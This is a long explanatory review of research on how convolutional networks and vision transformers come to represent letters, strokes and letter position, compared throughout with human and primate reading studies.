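The human matrices came from two online experiments with lower-case letters in 20 fonts. In the first, a search task, 222 people saw a ring of six letters, five the same and one different, and pressed a key as soon as they found the odd one out. The search takes longer when the two letters look alike. In the second, a categorisation task, 517 people were each given a target letter and then decided whether each letter they saw was the target. If the target was "a", the time they took to reject a "b" measured how similar the two letters looked. The group compared one half of the data with the other to estimate the highest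 correlation a model could be expected to reach, which was 0.89 for search and 0.78 for categorisation.

The object-trained network matched people fairly closely in the search experiment, with a correlation of 0.69 in its best layer. In both experiments, its middle and late layers matched people better than its early ones, and from layer 3 to layer 7 it matched them better than the letter-trained network did. The letter-trained network did better only in layer 1 of the search experiment, and its last three layers correlated weakly or not at all with the search results.

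The two networks' matrices correlated with each other at 0.98 in layer 1 and 0.88 in layer 2, but at only 0.36 in layer 6 and 0.30 in layer 7. Both networks may have learned the same stroke detectors in their early layers and different features in later ones, but part of the early agreement could come from the images themselves. An o and a c share most of their ink, so a single layer of filters is likely to respond to them similarly, whatever it has learned.

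The letter-trained network named 95.2 per cent of letters correctly, yet its late layers arranged the letters in an order unlike the human one, so a network's match with people should not be treated as a measure of its skill. The two networks also differed in the number and variety of their training images. The object-trained network learned from over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and the letter-trained network from about 70,000 images of letters in 26 classes. An earlier letter-trained network, trained on fewer fonts and less variation, had matched people even less well, and Janini and colleagues conclude that the variety of the training images has a clear effect. Some of the advantage of object training may therefore come from its more varied images.

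### Do strokes explain the similarities?

The group also tested features that psychologists had proposed for letters, such as straight lines and curves of different orientations, intersections, line endings and enclosed spaces. One of the researchers counted how often each feature occurred in every letter image. The matrix built from these counts correlated with human behaviour at 0.42 for search and 0.52 for categorisation, clearly less than the best layer of the object-trained network. From this and the good match of the middle and late layers, the group concluded that letter perception relies on features more complex than edge detectors.

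I would not read this as evidence against strokes.

The list records which parts a letter has, but not where they are. In a typeface with fully round bowls, b and d would have identical entries. The network's matrices for the convolutional layers also omit position, because the group summed each feature's activity over the whole image. But by the formula used for InceptionV1, a unit in layer 5 of AlexNet has a receptive field 163 pixels wide in a 224-pixel-wide image, so a single feature there can respond to a stem on the left of a bowl. The network's advantage over the list may therefore come from how strokes are arranged rather than from features unrelated to strokes. The experiments did not identify the features that separate the letters, so it is unknown whether they include curve detectors like those in InceptionV1.

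### Does learning letters change the features?

Training on letters did not detectably improve the object-trained network's match with people, as it should have if object features are only a starting point. The group gave the network 26 more outputs and continued its training on a mixture of photographs and letters. Its features changed little in the first five layers, where the matrices from before and after this training correlated at between 0.80 and nearly 1, and more in layers 6 and 7, where the correlations were 0.68 and 0.57. The best match with people became worse for search and did not differ detectably for categorisation. Further training on letters alone had no clear effect on the match for search and made it worse for categorisation.

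In another test, the group froze the object-trained network and attached a small letter network to each of its first five layers in turn. None of the five letter networks matched people better than the object-trained network did at its best. In the letter networks attached to layers 3, 4 and 5, the match with people declined from the object features they received to their last layer.

Finally, they looked for a group of features that specialised in letters. Between 3 and 22 per cent of the features in each layer of the object-trained network responded more to letters than to ImageNet photographs. These figures may overstate specialisation, because the test used more than 50,000 images and even a slight preference could pass it. A feature that merely prefers clean shapes to cluttered scenes would also pass. The letter-preferring features matched people no better than equally large random sets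 of other features. The similarities between letters therefore seem to depend on a distributed code rather than on a few letter units.

Based on this evidence, Janini and colleagues propose that people learning letters mostly learn to identify them from visual features they already have, and hardly change those features. The fine-tuning results fit this proposal, but they concern how similar letters look rather than how accurately anyone can name them. A change that made every letter easier to recognise by the same amount would not alter the order of the distances between letters, so it would not affect the correlations.

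### Letters from pictures of parks and cathedrals

In *Letter perception emerges from unsupervised deep learning and recycling of natural image features*, Testolin, Stoianov and Zorzi (2017) had reached the slightly different conclusion that letter perception relies mainly on general features, with some tuning to letters. Without labels at either stage, their network first learned features from images of natural and urban scenes, then learned letter features on top of them. Janini and colleagues report that the model's letter similarities correlated with human ones and that letters could still be decoded from noisy images. Decoding also worked better for fonts with low perimetric complexity, meaning that their letters have a short outline for the amount of ink.

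*Modelling early visual processes of illiterate populations with Deep Belief Networks* (Fottner, 2022) reports that the letter code became significantly worse without the first-stage features from natural and urban scenes. This is more direct evidence for reuse than a good decoding score, because it compares letter learning with and without the older features. But a network that loses its first stage may also lose a layer of processing. Separating the two effects would require keeping the layer and giving it random weights.

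Earlier simulations by Testolin show how far scene features can get without any letter features on top. Testolin (2015), in *Modeling cognition with generative neural networks*, used a restricted Boltzmann machine, a network with one layer of input units and one layer of hidden units, which learns to reproduce its input. Hidden unit *j* switches on with the probability

*p*<sub>j</sub> = σ(*b*<sub>j</sub> + Σ<sub>i</sub> *v*<sub>i</sub>*w*<sub>ij</sub>)

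where *v*<sub>i</sub> is the value of pixel *i*, *w*<sub>ij</sub> is the weight between the two, *b*<sub>j</sub> is a constant and σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. The network then runs the same weights backwards to redraw the image, and calculates the hidden units again from the redrawn version. Learning changes each weight in proportion to

*v*<sub>i</sub>*h*<sub>j</sub> − *v*′<sub>i</sub>*h*′<sub>j</sub>

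where *h*<sub>j</sub> is the activity of the hidden unit and the primes mark the values for the redrawn image. Once the network redraws its images well, the two products are about equal and the weights stop changing.

The training images were 153,600 patches of 40 × 40 pixels from photographs of Yosemite National Park, the Statue of Liberty and Notre-Dame. Testolin first whitened them, which strengthens fine detail relative to broad areas of light and dark. Many of the 800 hidden units then became stroke detectors. Some responded to short edges at a certain orientation, others to long straight lines that could cross the whole patch, and others to gratings of parallel stripes. He does not mention curve detectors.

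He then showed this network capital letters in 14 fonts, five sizes and 25 positions, including bold and italic versions. Without changing the network, he trained a linear classifier on its hidden units, and the classifier identified the letters with nearly 99 per cent accuracy. This result is stronger than AlexNet's pairwise scores because the classifier had to choose among all 26 letters. It suggests that a single layer of mostly straight stroke detectors may be enough to tell letters apart, as long as the classifier can combine them freely.

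It is harder to say how much of this is due to the scenes. A one-layer network trained on letters reached only about 95 per cent, but it had 500 hidden units instead of 800, and its letters were not whitened. Testolin notes that whitening may have helped, since it slightly improved classification even from the bare pixels. For the letter-trained networks, he divided the images into training and test sets at random, so the same fonts appeared in both. If he did the same with the scene-trained network, a test letter may have differed from a training letter only by a small shift, and the 99 per cent result would be weak evidence of how well the network would recognise new fonts.

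Janini and colleagues found that their object-trained AlexNet matched human behaviour better than the 2017 model in both experiments. They took this as support for their view that letter perception needs no tuning to letters. But AlexNet is also much deeper and learned from labelled objects, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of letter tuning.

### What could an untrained network do?

Janini and Konkle (2018), in *General Shape Features Allow for Categorization of Written Symbols Across Font Variation*, had already argued that general features are enough to sort letters and digits. The decoding scores support this, but they do not show that the network gained the information through object training. Alain and Bengio's probe classified handwritten digits with 98 per cent accuracy even on a network with random weights. The 95 to 97 per cent accuracy on pairs of letters could therefore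 come mostly from the architecture, although letters in unfamiliar fonts may be harder to classify than digits.

Janini and colleagues tested how well AlexNet with random weights matched human behaviour. The object-trained network matched it better than the random one in both experiments, and better than a direct comparison of pixels. Training on objects therefore changes which letters the network treats as similar, bringing the pattern closer to that of people. A decoding test on the random network would show whether training also makes letters easier to separate.

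The same test would be easy to run on Testolin's simulation, because the Computational Cognitive Neuroscience Lab in Padua offers the weights of the scene-trained network and the whitened letters for download on its web page *Deep unsupervised learning on graphic processors*. Someone could shuffle the weights, retrain the classifier and see how close it still comes to 99 per cent.

### Did ImageNet teach the network letters?

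ImageNet's labels don't identify the letters in a picture, but its photographs contain plenty of text. It has classes for menus, street signs, book jackets, comic books, websites and crossword puzzles, and many of the bottles and packets in its pictures have print on them. A network that has to distinguish a menu from a plate could benefit from features for print. Learning that a b in one font is the same letter as a b in another would do little to help it classify objects, but features for the shapes of common letters might form anyway.

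The main experiments do not rule out that the network may have learned about letters from text in its training photographs. In a side experiment that placed letters on scene backgrounds, the group removed scenes with clear text, but the object-trained AlexNet had learned from the ordinary ImageNet photographs. A direct test would train one network on photographs without text and another on the same number of ordinary photographs, then compare how well letters can be decoded from each.

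Testolin's simulation used patches of Yosemite and Notre-Dame, which can hardly contain much writing, so its high score makes it unlikely that a network needs to see text before letters become separable. Janini and colleagues also cite experiments on macaques that had never learned to distinguish letters. Researchers could still decode letters and words from the animals' inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. Neither result shows how much the text in ImageNet contributes to AlexNet's score. It could contribute nothing, or it could be what lets AlexNet separate the hardest pairs of letters.

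### Does the network use the difference between letters?

AlexNet trained only on objects is not trained to tell b from d, and the difference may persist from layer to layer only because nothing in training removes it. To test whether the network uses this difference to classify objects, one could find the direction in a layer that separates the two letters, set the activation along it to its average value, and check whether the object labels change. They might change more for street signs and book jackets, which often contain text, than for dogs.

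A readout trained for one task may be useless for another, even when both could use the same features. Fottner trained a network first on natural and urban scenes and then on six geometrical shapes, which it learned to name with 99.8 per cent accuracy. Fottner then tested whether it would sort letters by their overall shape, for example by calling an A a triangle. It did so in only one of five fonts and scored below chance in the other four. A new classifier trained on the same hidden units might well have separated the letters.

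## What happens inside a convolutional network that is trained to read words?

A network trained only to name objects can represent the difference between b and d without using it. Once it must also name written words, its answers depend on such differences, and training can strengthen any features that help. Hannagan, Agrawal and colleagues retrained an object network in this way to test a theory about how people learn to read (*Emergence of a compositional neural code for written words*, 2021).

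Writing is too recent for humans to have evolved a brain area for it, but people who learn to read develop a patch of cortex, low on the left side of the brain, that responds more to written words than to other images. Neuroscientists call it the visual word form area. According to the neuronal recycling hypothesis, this area develops when reading takes over part of the system that recognises faces and objects. The biased connectivity hypothesis holds that this part of the cortex is already connected to the areas for spoken language before a child learns to read, which would explain why the visual word form area lies in nearly the same place in different people.

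The group used CORnet-Z, a small convolutional network whose four convolutional layers are named after areas V1, V2, V4 and IT of the visual cortex. They trained it first on pictures of objects and scenes, then on 1,000 written words in various positions, sizes, fonts and cases. To test the second hypothesis, they compared a network in which every unit of a late layer connected to the outputs with one in which only some did. *Minimal computational models accounting for emergence of a specific region* (2021), a summary by CEA, the French research organisation behind much of the work, reports that the network most resembled the brain area when some units had privileged connections to the word outputs.

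A small set of units became selective for words, and when the group removed them, the damage was specific to reading. This is evidence that the network uses these units, and it is strongest in the version where all units connect to the word outputs. If only a subset does, removing that subset disconnects the word outputs, so the wiring alone explains the loss of reading. *Intracerebral Electrical Stimulation of the Left Occipito-Temporal Cortex Induces Pure Alexia* (Marchive, Angelini and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar human case, in which electrical stimulation of that region caused a selective loss of reading.

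### Learning a thousand words

Agrawal and Dehaene then examined how such units represent a word. They first trained CORnet-Z on ImageNet's 1,000 object classes for 50 passes through the data. They then added 1,000 outputs for words and trained the whole network on objects and words together for another 30 passes. For comparison, they gave "illiterate" networks the same amount of training on objects alone.

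The French words had three to eight letters. Each appeared in 1,300 training images and 50 test images, all with plain backgrounds. The training images used Arial and Times New Roman, and the test images used Comic Sans, Courier and Calibri, so the accuracy of 88.2 per cent is for fonts the network had not seen in training. Networks trained on other languages did about as well or better, with 87.5 per cent for English, 90.9 for Malayalam, 92.2 for Chinese and 95.5 for Telugu. Accuracy on objects fell only slightly, from 36.8 to 36.4 per cent.

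The network recognised words much more accurately than objects at least partly because, as Agrawal and Dehaene point out, text on a plain background varies much less than objects in photographs. It might do far worse on a shop sign behind a tree. The small vocabulary also made the task easier. If only one of the 1,000 words starts with K and ends with T, the network can identify it from those two letters. The training labels were also for whole words, so the network did not have to learn to identify every letter. High accuracy therefore does not show that the network has a recogniser for each character.

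### Which units prefer words?

Agrawal and Dehaene counted a unit as word-selective if its response to words exceeded its response to faces, houses, bodies and tools by three standard deviations. By this test, the number of word-selective units rose from about four to between 40 and 100 after word training.

The test has a weakness because the words were clean text on a plain background, while the faces, houses and bodies came from photographs. A unit could pass just by responding strongly to thin dark lines on white. But text in an unfamiliar script looks just as clean, and many more units responded selectively to the script the network had learned than to the others. So at least part of the selectivity comes from the shapes of the learned characters.

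Some units did respond to unfamiliar scripts, and more seemed to do so when the script resembled one used in training. The network trained on English had more units selective for Malayalam than for Chinese, presumably because Malayalam and the Latin alphabet both have many rounded shapes. In a network trained on both English and French, almost every unit selective for one language was also selective for the other. In a network trained on English and Chinese, 75 per cent of the units selective for Chinese also responded to English, and 84 per cent of those selective for English also responded to Chinese. These units seem to detect visual features that scripts can share, which fits the recycling hypothesis well.

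Two other studies looked at what such units might do before they specialise. *Unveiling the origin of the word-specific area with the object space model* starts from the finding that networks trained only on objects can distinguish words fairly well. In such a network, some objects produce activity patterns closer to those of words. In people, the visual word form area responded more strongly to these objects than to others. *Topographic Neural Networks show neural recycling of labile units during reading acquisition*, a student thesis, examines the hypothesis that reading recruits neurons that had little or no earlier preference. As its title indicates, it found recycling of such changeable units in a network whose units have positions on a map, like cells in the cortex.

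### Where does selectivity for words begin?

The share of word-selective units in the French network rose with each layer. The table also gives the approximate number of these units in each layer and the width of the layer's receptive fields, both calculated from the structure of CORnet-Z.

| Layer | Share of units that are word-selective | Approximate number | Receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
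| V1 | 0.02% | 40 | 11 |
| V2 | 0.6% | 600 | 27 |
| V4 | 1.76% | 880 | 59 |
| IT | 3.61% | 910 | 123 |
| Pooled IT | 13.6% | 70 | whole image |

The last row shows the second-to-last layer of the network, which averages the responses of each IT filter over its 7 × 7 positions in the image and so turns 49 units into one. This layer has no weights to learn, yet the share of word-selective units rises there from 3.61 to 13.6 per cent. A likely reason is that an IT unit responds to a word only when the word falls in its receptive field, so its responses to words vary a lot and it may miss the threshold of three standard deviations. Averaging evens out this variation. The rise is therefore weak evidence that the network becomes more specialised at this layer.

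The few selective units in V1 are unlikely to be letter detectors. In one test, letters could occupy eight positions across an image 224 pixels wide, which leaves up to 28 pixels for each. A V1 unit with a receptive field of 11 pixels would cover less than half of a letter's width. It can respond more strongly to J than to X because J contains a stroke it detects, but it can't respond to the whole J. A V2 unit covers about one letter, a V4 unit about two and an IT unit about four.

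Agrawal and Dehaene also measured how different letter pairs look to the network. They calculated the distance between two patterns of activity as

*d* = 1 − *r*

where *r* is the correlation between them. Three units that respond with 1, 2 and 3 to one pair and with 2, 4 and 6 to another give *r* = 1 and *d* = 0, since the pattern is the same and only its strength differs. If the second pair instead produces 3, 2 and 1, then *r* = −1 and *d* = 2. With 49 letter pairs, there are 1,176 distances. On average they were larger in the French-trained networks than in the illiterate ones from V4 onwards. Single letters gave a similar result.

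In a comparison of two Indian scripts, Telugu letter pairs were more distinct in the network trained on Telugu, and Malayalam pairs in the network trained on Malayalam, again from V4 onwards. The effect therefore depends on what the network learned to read, and not just on some letter pairs being easier to tell apart.

The first two layers show no clear difference, which supports the idea that reading reuses the early features of an object network. Those features may still have changed, though, because individual filters can change while the average distance stays the same. Agrawal and Dehaene also used feature visualisation on the units most active for the words AIR, PAIN and SQUARE. In V1 and V2, the images contained dark lines and curves on a white background. The white probably comes from the background of the training words, so word training may have adjusted even the early layers.

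The experiment also did not include a network trained on words from scratch, so it is hard to say whether training on objects helped the network learn to read or whether word training alone would have produced equally good early features. Janini and colleagues' letter-trained AlexNet did well without any training on objects, at least on single letters.

### Letter pairs or letter positions?

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether readers represent letter order by ordered pairs, such as OR and RO, or by each letter's approximate position in the word. Studying networks has not always helped to settle this. According to Di Bono and Zorzi, Dandurand and colleagues interpreted the hidden layer of an earlier network as evidence for letter pairs, but Hannagan and colleagues reanalysed the same network and concluded that it used single letters at approximate positions.

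In their 2021 study, Hannagan and colleagues still predicted a mixture, with some neurons tuned to letters at certain positions and others to letter pairs. For the 2024 study, Agrawal and Dehaene tried to predict each word-selective unit's response to 1,000 words from the letters alone. They described a word by 208 numbers, one for each of the 26 letters in each of eight places, with 1 for a letter that is present and 0 for one that is not. The predicted response is

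*y* = Σ<sub>i</sub> *x*<sub>i</sub>*b*<sub>i</sub>

where *x*<sub>i</sub> is one of these numbers and *b*<sub>i</sub> is its weight for that unit. The fitting procedure favours small weights and sets many of them to zero.

The two then varied how words line up with the eight places. The predictions were best when the first letters of a word were counted from the left edge and the last letters from the right. In this scheme, FORM has F in place 1, O in place 2, R in place 7 and M in place 8. FROM differs only in having R in place 2 and O in place 7. A unit whose only weight is 3 for O in place 2 responds with 3 to FORM and 0 to FROM. If the unit also has a weight of 3 for O in place 7, it responds with 3 to both words, so its response doesn't distinguish them.

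All three schemes have 208 weights, so the best one did not win simply by having more freedom to fit the data. But the comparison did not include a scheme made of letter pairs, so this result alone can't rule out letter pairs.

### From image position to ordinal position

A unit that prefers O as the second letter must respond to it wherever the word appears in the image. Agrawal and Dehaene tested this with strings that contained one copy of the letter a unit responds to most and three copies of the letter it responds to least. With o and x, for example, the strings are oxxx, xoxx, xxox and xxxo. They showed each string at five positions in the image, for a total of 20 images.

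If the string starts at image position *s* and the o is its *k*th letter, the o lies at image position *s* + *k* − 1. A unit that detects an o at image position 4 therefore responds whenever *s* + *k* = 5, for example to xoxx starting at 3 and to oxxx starting at 4. A unit that detects an o as the first letter of a word responds whenever *k* = 1, whatever the value of *s*.

The word-selective units changed from one type to the other across the layers:

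| Layer | Tied to image position | Tied to position in the string |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 100% | 0% |
| V2 | 46.5% | 7.8% |
| V4 | 56% | 11.8% |
| IT | 20.8% | 37.3% |
| Pooled IT | 3.4% | 83.1% |

Many of the remaining units had mixed responses. Some responded to their letter at any position, so they could help identify the letters of FORM but not their order. A program sorted the units by fixed rules, which kept the researchers from picking only the ones that suited their account. The program also left out units with weak responses, so the percentages describe the more active ones.

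A unit that responds to a letter beside a blank space makes it easy to find a word's first and last letters. In xoxx, the o has a letter on either side, while in oxxx it has a blank on its left. Agrawal and Dehaene call such units "space bigrams". They respond to ordered pairs of characters, as in the older theory, but one of the two characters can be a space, which is the most frequent character in English and French text.

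A space bigram unit and a unit for the first letter behave alike as long as there are no gaps inside the word. To separate them, Agrawal and Dehaene inserted blanks between the letters:

| String | Unit for o after a blank | Unit for o in first place |
|---|---|---|
| oxxx | responds | responds |
| xoxx | silent | silent |
| o x x | responds | responds |
| x o x | responds | silent |

The middle and right columns differ only for the last string. Units in V2 and V4 behaved like those in the middle column, and units in IT and the pooled layer like those in the right column. One V2 unit, for example, responded to a J at the start of a word, but only if the J was at the third position in the image. In the spaced strings, it responded to a J at that position whenever a blank came before the J, even in the middle of the string. So the units that seemed to track position in the string, 7.8 per cent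 of those in V2 and 11.8 per cent of those in V4, were mostly detecting a nearby blank.

### How the layers compute a letter's place

Agrawal and Dehaene looked at an IT unit's strongest inputs from V4 to find out how it becomes tuned to position. The unit they use as their main example responds best to G in the first position and weakly to other curved letters. Two types of V4 unit excite it. Some respond to G anywhere in their receptive field, and others respond to several round letters, including G and O, but only to the right of a blank. V4 units of both types that respond best to other letters inhibit it.

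In an example with invented numbers, a G adds 5 wherever it appears, a round letter after a blank adds 4, and an O subtracts 3. The unit responds only if the total exceeds 6. A word that starts with G gives 5 + 4 = 9, so the unit responds. A word with G in the middle gives 5, and a word that starts with O gives 4 − 3 = 1, so the unit does not respond to either. The unit therefore detects "G in first place", although none of its inputs does so alone.

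The units that prefer letters in the middle of a word have a different pattern of inputs. V4 units for their preferred letter excite them, and space bigram units inhibit them. A unit that prefers O in the middle of a word would respond to FORM and FROM but not to OVER or HERO, where the O is next to a blank.

FORM and FROM both have an O in the middle, an F after a blank and an M before one, so neither the O alone nor the space bigrams at the edges can separate them. The network has to combine the O with its distance from the edge of the word. Suppose an IT unit receives 1 from a detector for O at the centre of its receptive field and 1 from a detector, placed one letter further to the left, for any letter after a blank. The unit then subtracts a threshold of 1. For FORM, the O and the F at the start of the word give 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. For FROM, the letter to the left of the O is an R with no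 blank before it, so the total is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.

This second circuit is an illustration, and Agrawal and Dehaene did not trace it. But they do describe units sensitive to a blank at some distance, and an IT unit's input is wide enough for such a circuit because it covers a 5 × 5 grid of V4 positions.

The same IT filter is applied to every part of the image, so it can detect the O in FORM wherever the word lies. The pooled layer can keep letter order even though it averages over all positions, because the filter's response already depends on where the O is relative to the edge of the word. Averaging discards only where in the image the filter responded.

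V1 filters for coarse patterns, which respond to broad areas of light and dark, mainly influence the V2 units that detect blanks, while V1 filters for fine detail mainly influence the V2 units that detect letter shapes at particular positions. From a distance, a printed word looks like a grey bar, so a coarse filter can find its edge without identifying any letter. Agrawal and Dehaene point to a similarity with InceptionV1, which has units that find the boundaries of objects partly from a change between fine and coarse texture.

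The wiring is good evidence for how the example units get their tuning, but it doesn't show how much the letter units depend on general stroke detectors. When Agrawal and Dehaene ranked the inputs of an IT unit, they considered only V4 units that were already word-selective, which make up less than 2 per cent of that layer. They would have excluded an ordinary curve detector that responds equally to a G and a teacup, even if it had a large weight. They also didn't remove the space bigram units to see whether the network then confuses the order of letters. Until someone does, the only evidence that these units help to name words is their weights and responses.

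### What happens in longer words?

Tuning to letter position was sharpest for the first two and last two letters of a word and broader in between. In a four-letter word, every letter is therefore in a position where tuning is sharpest. CASUAL and CAUSAL are harder to distinguish because they differ only in their third and fourth letters, where tuning is broader.

Suppose a unit for S has a weight of 3 in the second place and 0.5 in the second-to-last. Moving the S from second to third place in a four-letter word then changes the unit's response by 2.5. A unit for S in the middle of a longer word might have weights of 2 for the third letter and 1.5 for the fourth, so its responses to CASUAL and CAUSAL would differ by only 0.5. The network would need several such units, or a very reliable one, to tell these two words apart.

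Similarly, people can read a sentence fairly easily when letters inside the words are swapped, as long as the first and last letters stay in place. The network has this weakness because its only fixed points for measuring position are the blanks at the edges.

Agrawal, Hari and Arun (2020), in *A compositional neural code in high-level visual cortex*, explained how people read jumbled words in a similar way, using model neurons that respond to a string by adding up their responses to its letters. Distances between strings in this model predicted people's performance in visual searches and their responses to jumbled words. However, the model started with neurons already tuned to letter shapes, not with pixels. Such tuning may develop as it did in the later network.

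### Are there units for single letters?

The images that maximised a unit's response became more complex in later layers. From the IT layer onwards, they contained fragments of words that partly matched the word used to choose the unit. The fragments appeared several times across the image, at least one letter apart. The repetition is consistent with units that respond to a pattern wherever it appears, and the spacing is consistent with units that detect blanks.

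Agrawal and Dehaene expressly reject the idea that such images prove the network has a unit for each letter or word fragment. They expect that a unit selective for O would also respond to a ball, and some of their example units respond to several letters. In their view, a letter corresponds to a pattern of activity across many units, and a word to a larger pattern in which only a few units are active. They compare this code to a barcode. It is the same kind of distributed code as in the example with O, C and Q, except that each unit's response now also depends on the letter's position.

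The term "word-selective" has the same problem when researchers apply it to the brain. *Prototypes of the Mind* (2026) looks for images that characterise different areas of the visual cortex. For one word area towards the back of the brain, these included stop signs, clocks and the fronts of buses, all with prominent lettering. For the visual word form area, many unexpectedly showed food. The paper suggests this is because food and print share dense textures, repeated round shapes or fine patterns. If so, an area can prefer words to faces and houses and still respond strongly to something that isn't writing.

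### Other networks

The space bigram account comes from networks with one small architecture, and Agrawal and Dehaene did the detailed analysis only on the French ones. They expect to find differences in other networks. For example, a network that reads Chinese might need units that code the position of groups of strokes relative to the top and bottom of a character as well as its sides. They had trained such networks but had not yet analysed them in detail.

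The 2025 study *Convolutional networks can model the functional modulation of the MEG responses* used a larger network, VGG-11, and a vocabulary of 10,000 Finnish words. It compared activity in the network's layers with recordings from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the weak magnetic fields that brain activity produces. The study presented people and the network with the same words, made-up words, strings of consonants, strings of symbols and words hidden in visual noise. After a few changes meant to make it more like a brain, the network reproduced three MEG responses: an early one to visual features, a later one to strings of letters, and a still later one linked to words.

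This suggests that convolutional networks can handle far more than 1,000 words. It is a weaker test of the brain model, because the changes were made after the standard network had failed to reproduce all three responses. The comparison also covered only how strongly whole layers respond, so it does not test the claim that letter order depends on blanks.

In *Inducing Dyslexia in Vision Language Models*, Honarmand, Sharma and colleagues (2025) repeated the removal experiment in a much larger system, Qwen2-VL-72B, which is a language model that also receives image tokens. They ranked units by how much more they responded to written words than to scrambled words, faces and objects. They then set a growing share of the top-ranked units to zero until the model scored below 65 per cent on a test of telling real words from invented ones. This took about 6.9 per cent of the units they examined,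 which were in the part of the model that handles language.

The group deliberately removed enough units to cause a reading deficit, so the important result is that the deficit was selective. On new words, the model again fell below the threshold, but its scores on visual puzzles and sentence comprehension did not drop. When the group removed the same number of random units, reading stayed above the threshold and visual reasoning got worse. However, the puzzle test had only 12 items, so a single answer changes the score by more than 8 percentage points.

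After Honarmand and colleagues removed units that prefer words, the model got worse at items that depend on sound, such as BRAKE and BREAK, but not significantly worse at items with swapped letters, such as GOLVE for GLOVE. The removed units therefore seem to do something different from the ordinal units in CORnet-Z, which were also selected for their preference for words. This preference does not show which step of reading a unit contributes to.

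### Does the brain use the same code?

*Modality-Specific and Amodal Language Processing by Single Neurons* (Lakretz, Friedmann and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison so far. The researchers recorded more than 1,000 neurons in 21 epilepsy patients, who had electrodes implanted for medical reasons, while the patients read and listened to sentences. Some of the neurons were in the fusiform gyrus, the part of the cortex that contains the visual word form area.

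One of them, on the right side of the brain, responded to words with k, v, w, y or z. These letters all contain a V shape in some orientation, so the neuron seems to detect a combination of strokes rather than a particular character. It responded to k and v at the beginning of a word and to y and z in the middle. Another neuron, on the left side, responded to w in the middle or at the end of a word, as in "flowers", but not at the beginning, as in "will".

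Both neurons combine a shape with an approximate position, as the network's units do. But the right half of the brain mainly processes the left half of the visual field, where the first letters of a word lie if the reader looks at its middle. The left half mainly processes the right half of the visual field, where the last letters lie. Lakretz and colleagues note that the two neurons' preferences fit this arrangement. The neurons could therefore be responding to a letter's place in the image, like the units in V1, rather than its place in the word. The x and o strings could distinguish between these possibilities, because they shift the whole word without changing the letter's place in it.

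The evidence also covers few neurons. Lakretz and colleagues show detailed profiles for the seven fusiform neurons with the strongest responses. The journal's editors judged the support for the study's central claims incomplete, partly because it is unclear how many neurons represent the features in question.

*Distilling the neural code of invariant visual word recognition*, a conference abstract by Agrawal, reports recordings from macaques trained on letter tasks for five days. Most of their neurons in inferotemporal cortex, the area that gives the IT layer its name, responded to letters at fixed positions in the image, but some tracked position in the string. Agrawal considers the recordings consistent with the space bigram account. They are at least as consistent with the macaques having barely begun to learn an ordinal code, or with macaques never relying on one much. Five days is very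 little compared with the years people spend learning to read.

It is also uncertain whether the network's last layers correspond to the visual word form area. According to the reviewers of *A compositional neural code in high-level visual cortex*, the study's brain imaging placed the code made of single letters in the lateral occipital cortex and linked the visual word form area to knowledge of words. If so, the network's ordinal units would match an earlier stage of human reading, and its word outputs might be the better counterpart of the visual word form area. *Functional Specialization of the Visual Word Form Area During Word Reading* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that different parts of the area play different roles, so a single layer may not be enough to represent it.

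Fonts pose another challenge. Agrawal and Dehaene's network had to give the same answer for a word in any font or case, which rewards it for ignoring both. *A Matter of Font* tested the human area with brand names, which people usually see in the same lettering. The area was more sensitive to a change of font than to a change between capitals and small letters. If it contained only abstract letters, it should hardly respond to either change. But brand names are a special case, and the area may store familiar lettering as well as a more abstract code. A network might do the same if it were trained on words that each had their own typical font, but this network's training images varied the font freely.

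The human area also responds to speech (Wang, Dubarry and colleagues, 2025, *Revealing the co-existence of written and spoken language coding neural populations*). CORnet-Z receives no sound, and its word labels have no connection to pronunciation. CEA calls this a limitation of the 2021 model and suggests a network that combines visual and spoken input and has both forward and backward connections.

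## Do vision transformers also build characters from strokes?

The curve detectors in InceptionV1 and the letter units in CORnet-Z depend on filters that slide across the image in small steps. A vision transformer starts by cutting the image into patches, and its attention heads can then connect any two patches, even in the first layer. It could therefore recognise a letter without assembling strokes into larger and larger curves beforehand.

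### What the patch grid does to a letter

InceptionV1's first filters are 7 pixels wide and move 2 pixels at a time, so a stroke at the edge of one receptive field lies near the middle of another. A typical vision transformer divides the image into patches that are 16 pixels wide and don't overlap, so a letter's size and position determine whether it fits in one patch or is split across several.

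A letter of 10 × 10 pixels fits into a single 16 × 16 patch if it starts in one of the patch's first 7 columns and one of its first 7 rows. If all starting points are equally likely, this happens in 7/16 × 7/16, or 19 per cent, of cases. The letter covers two patches in 49 per cent of cases and four in 32 per cent. A letter of 24 × 24 pixels never fits into one patch, so the network has to join its strokes across tokens. It spans two patches horizontally if it starts in one of the first 9 columns, and three otherwise. The same applies vertically with rows. It therefore covers four patches in 32 per cent of cases, six in 49 per cent and nine in 19 per cent.

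Even a letter small enough to fit inside a patch can lie in 7 × 7 = 49 places within it, and each place gives a different vector. A sliding filter responds to a stroke in the same way wherever the stroke appears, but a transformer has to learn that all 49 vectors stand for the same letter. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), a study of the features in three transformers, describes a first-layer feature with this limit. It responds to L-shaped corners that line up with the patch grid, but not when the same corner is spread over several patches.

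Words have the same problem in PIXEL, a transformer that learns language from pictures of text, because the patch boundaries cut a word such as "cool" in different places depending on what comes before it. In *Pixology*, Tatariya, Araujo and colleagues (2024) tested how well a probe could tell which of 1,000 words a sentence contained. Accuracy rose until layer 7 in PIXEL, but only until layer 4 in a smaller version trained on text spaced so that no patch crossed a word boundary. Another version, which also limited each patch to two characters, did worse than the original PIXEL on such tests, so aligning patches with the text does not by itself guarantee better results.

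Smaller patches can also help. *PEaCE* (Zhang, Heaton and colleagues, 2024) trained a transformer with patches of either 10 or 16 pixels to transcribe scientific text and formulas. The table gives the percentage of images it transcribed without error.

| Test images | 10-pixel patches | 16-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated text | 98.3 | 94.9 |
| Table cells from real papers | 51.1 | 42.0 |
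| Mathematical formulas | 36.9 | 19.5 |

The group attributes this to each vector having to encode too much when patches are large. In their example, a single 20-pixel patch holds all three characters of *a*<sub>ij</sub>, while 8-pixel patches spread them over six vectors. This is plausible, but 10-pixel patches also give the network about two and a half times as many tokens to compute with, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

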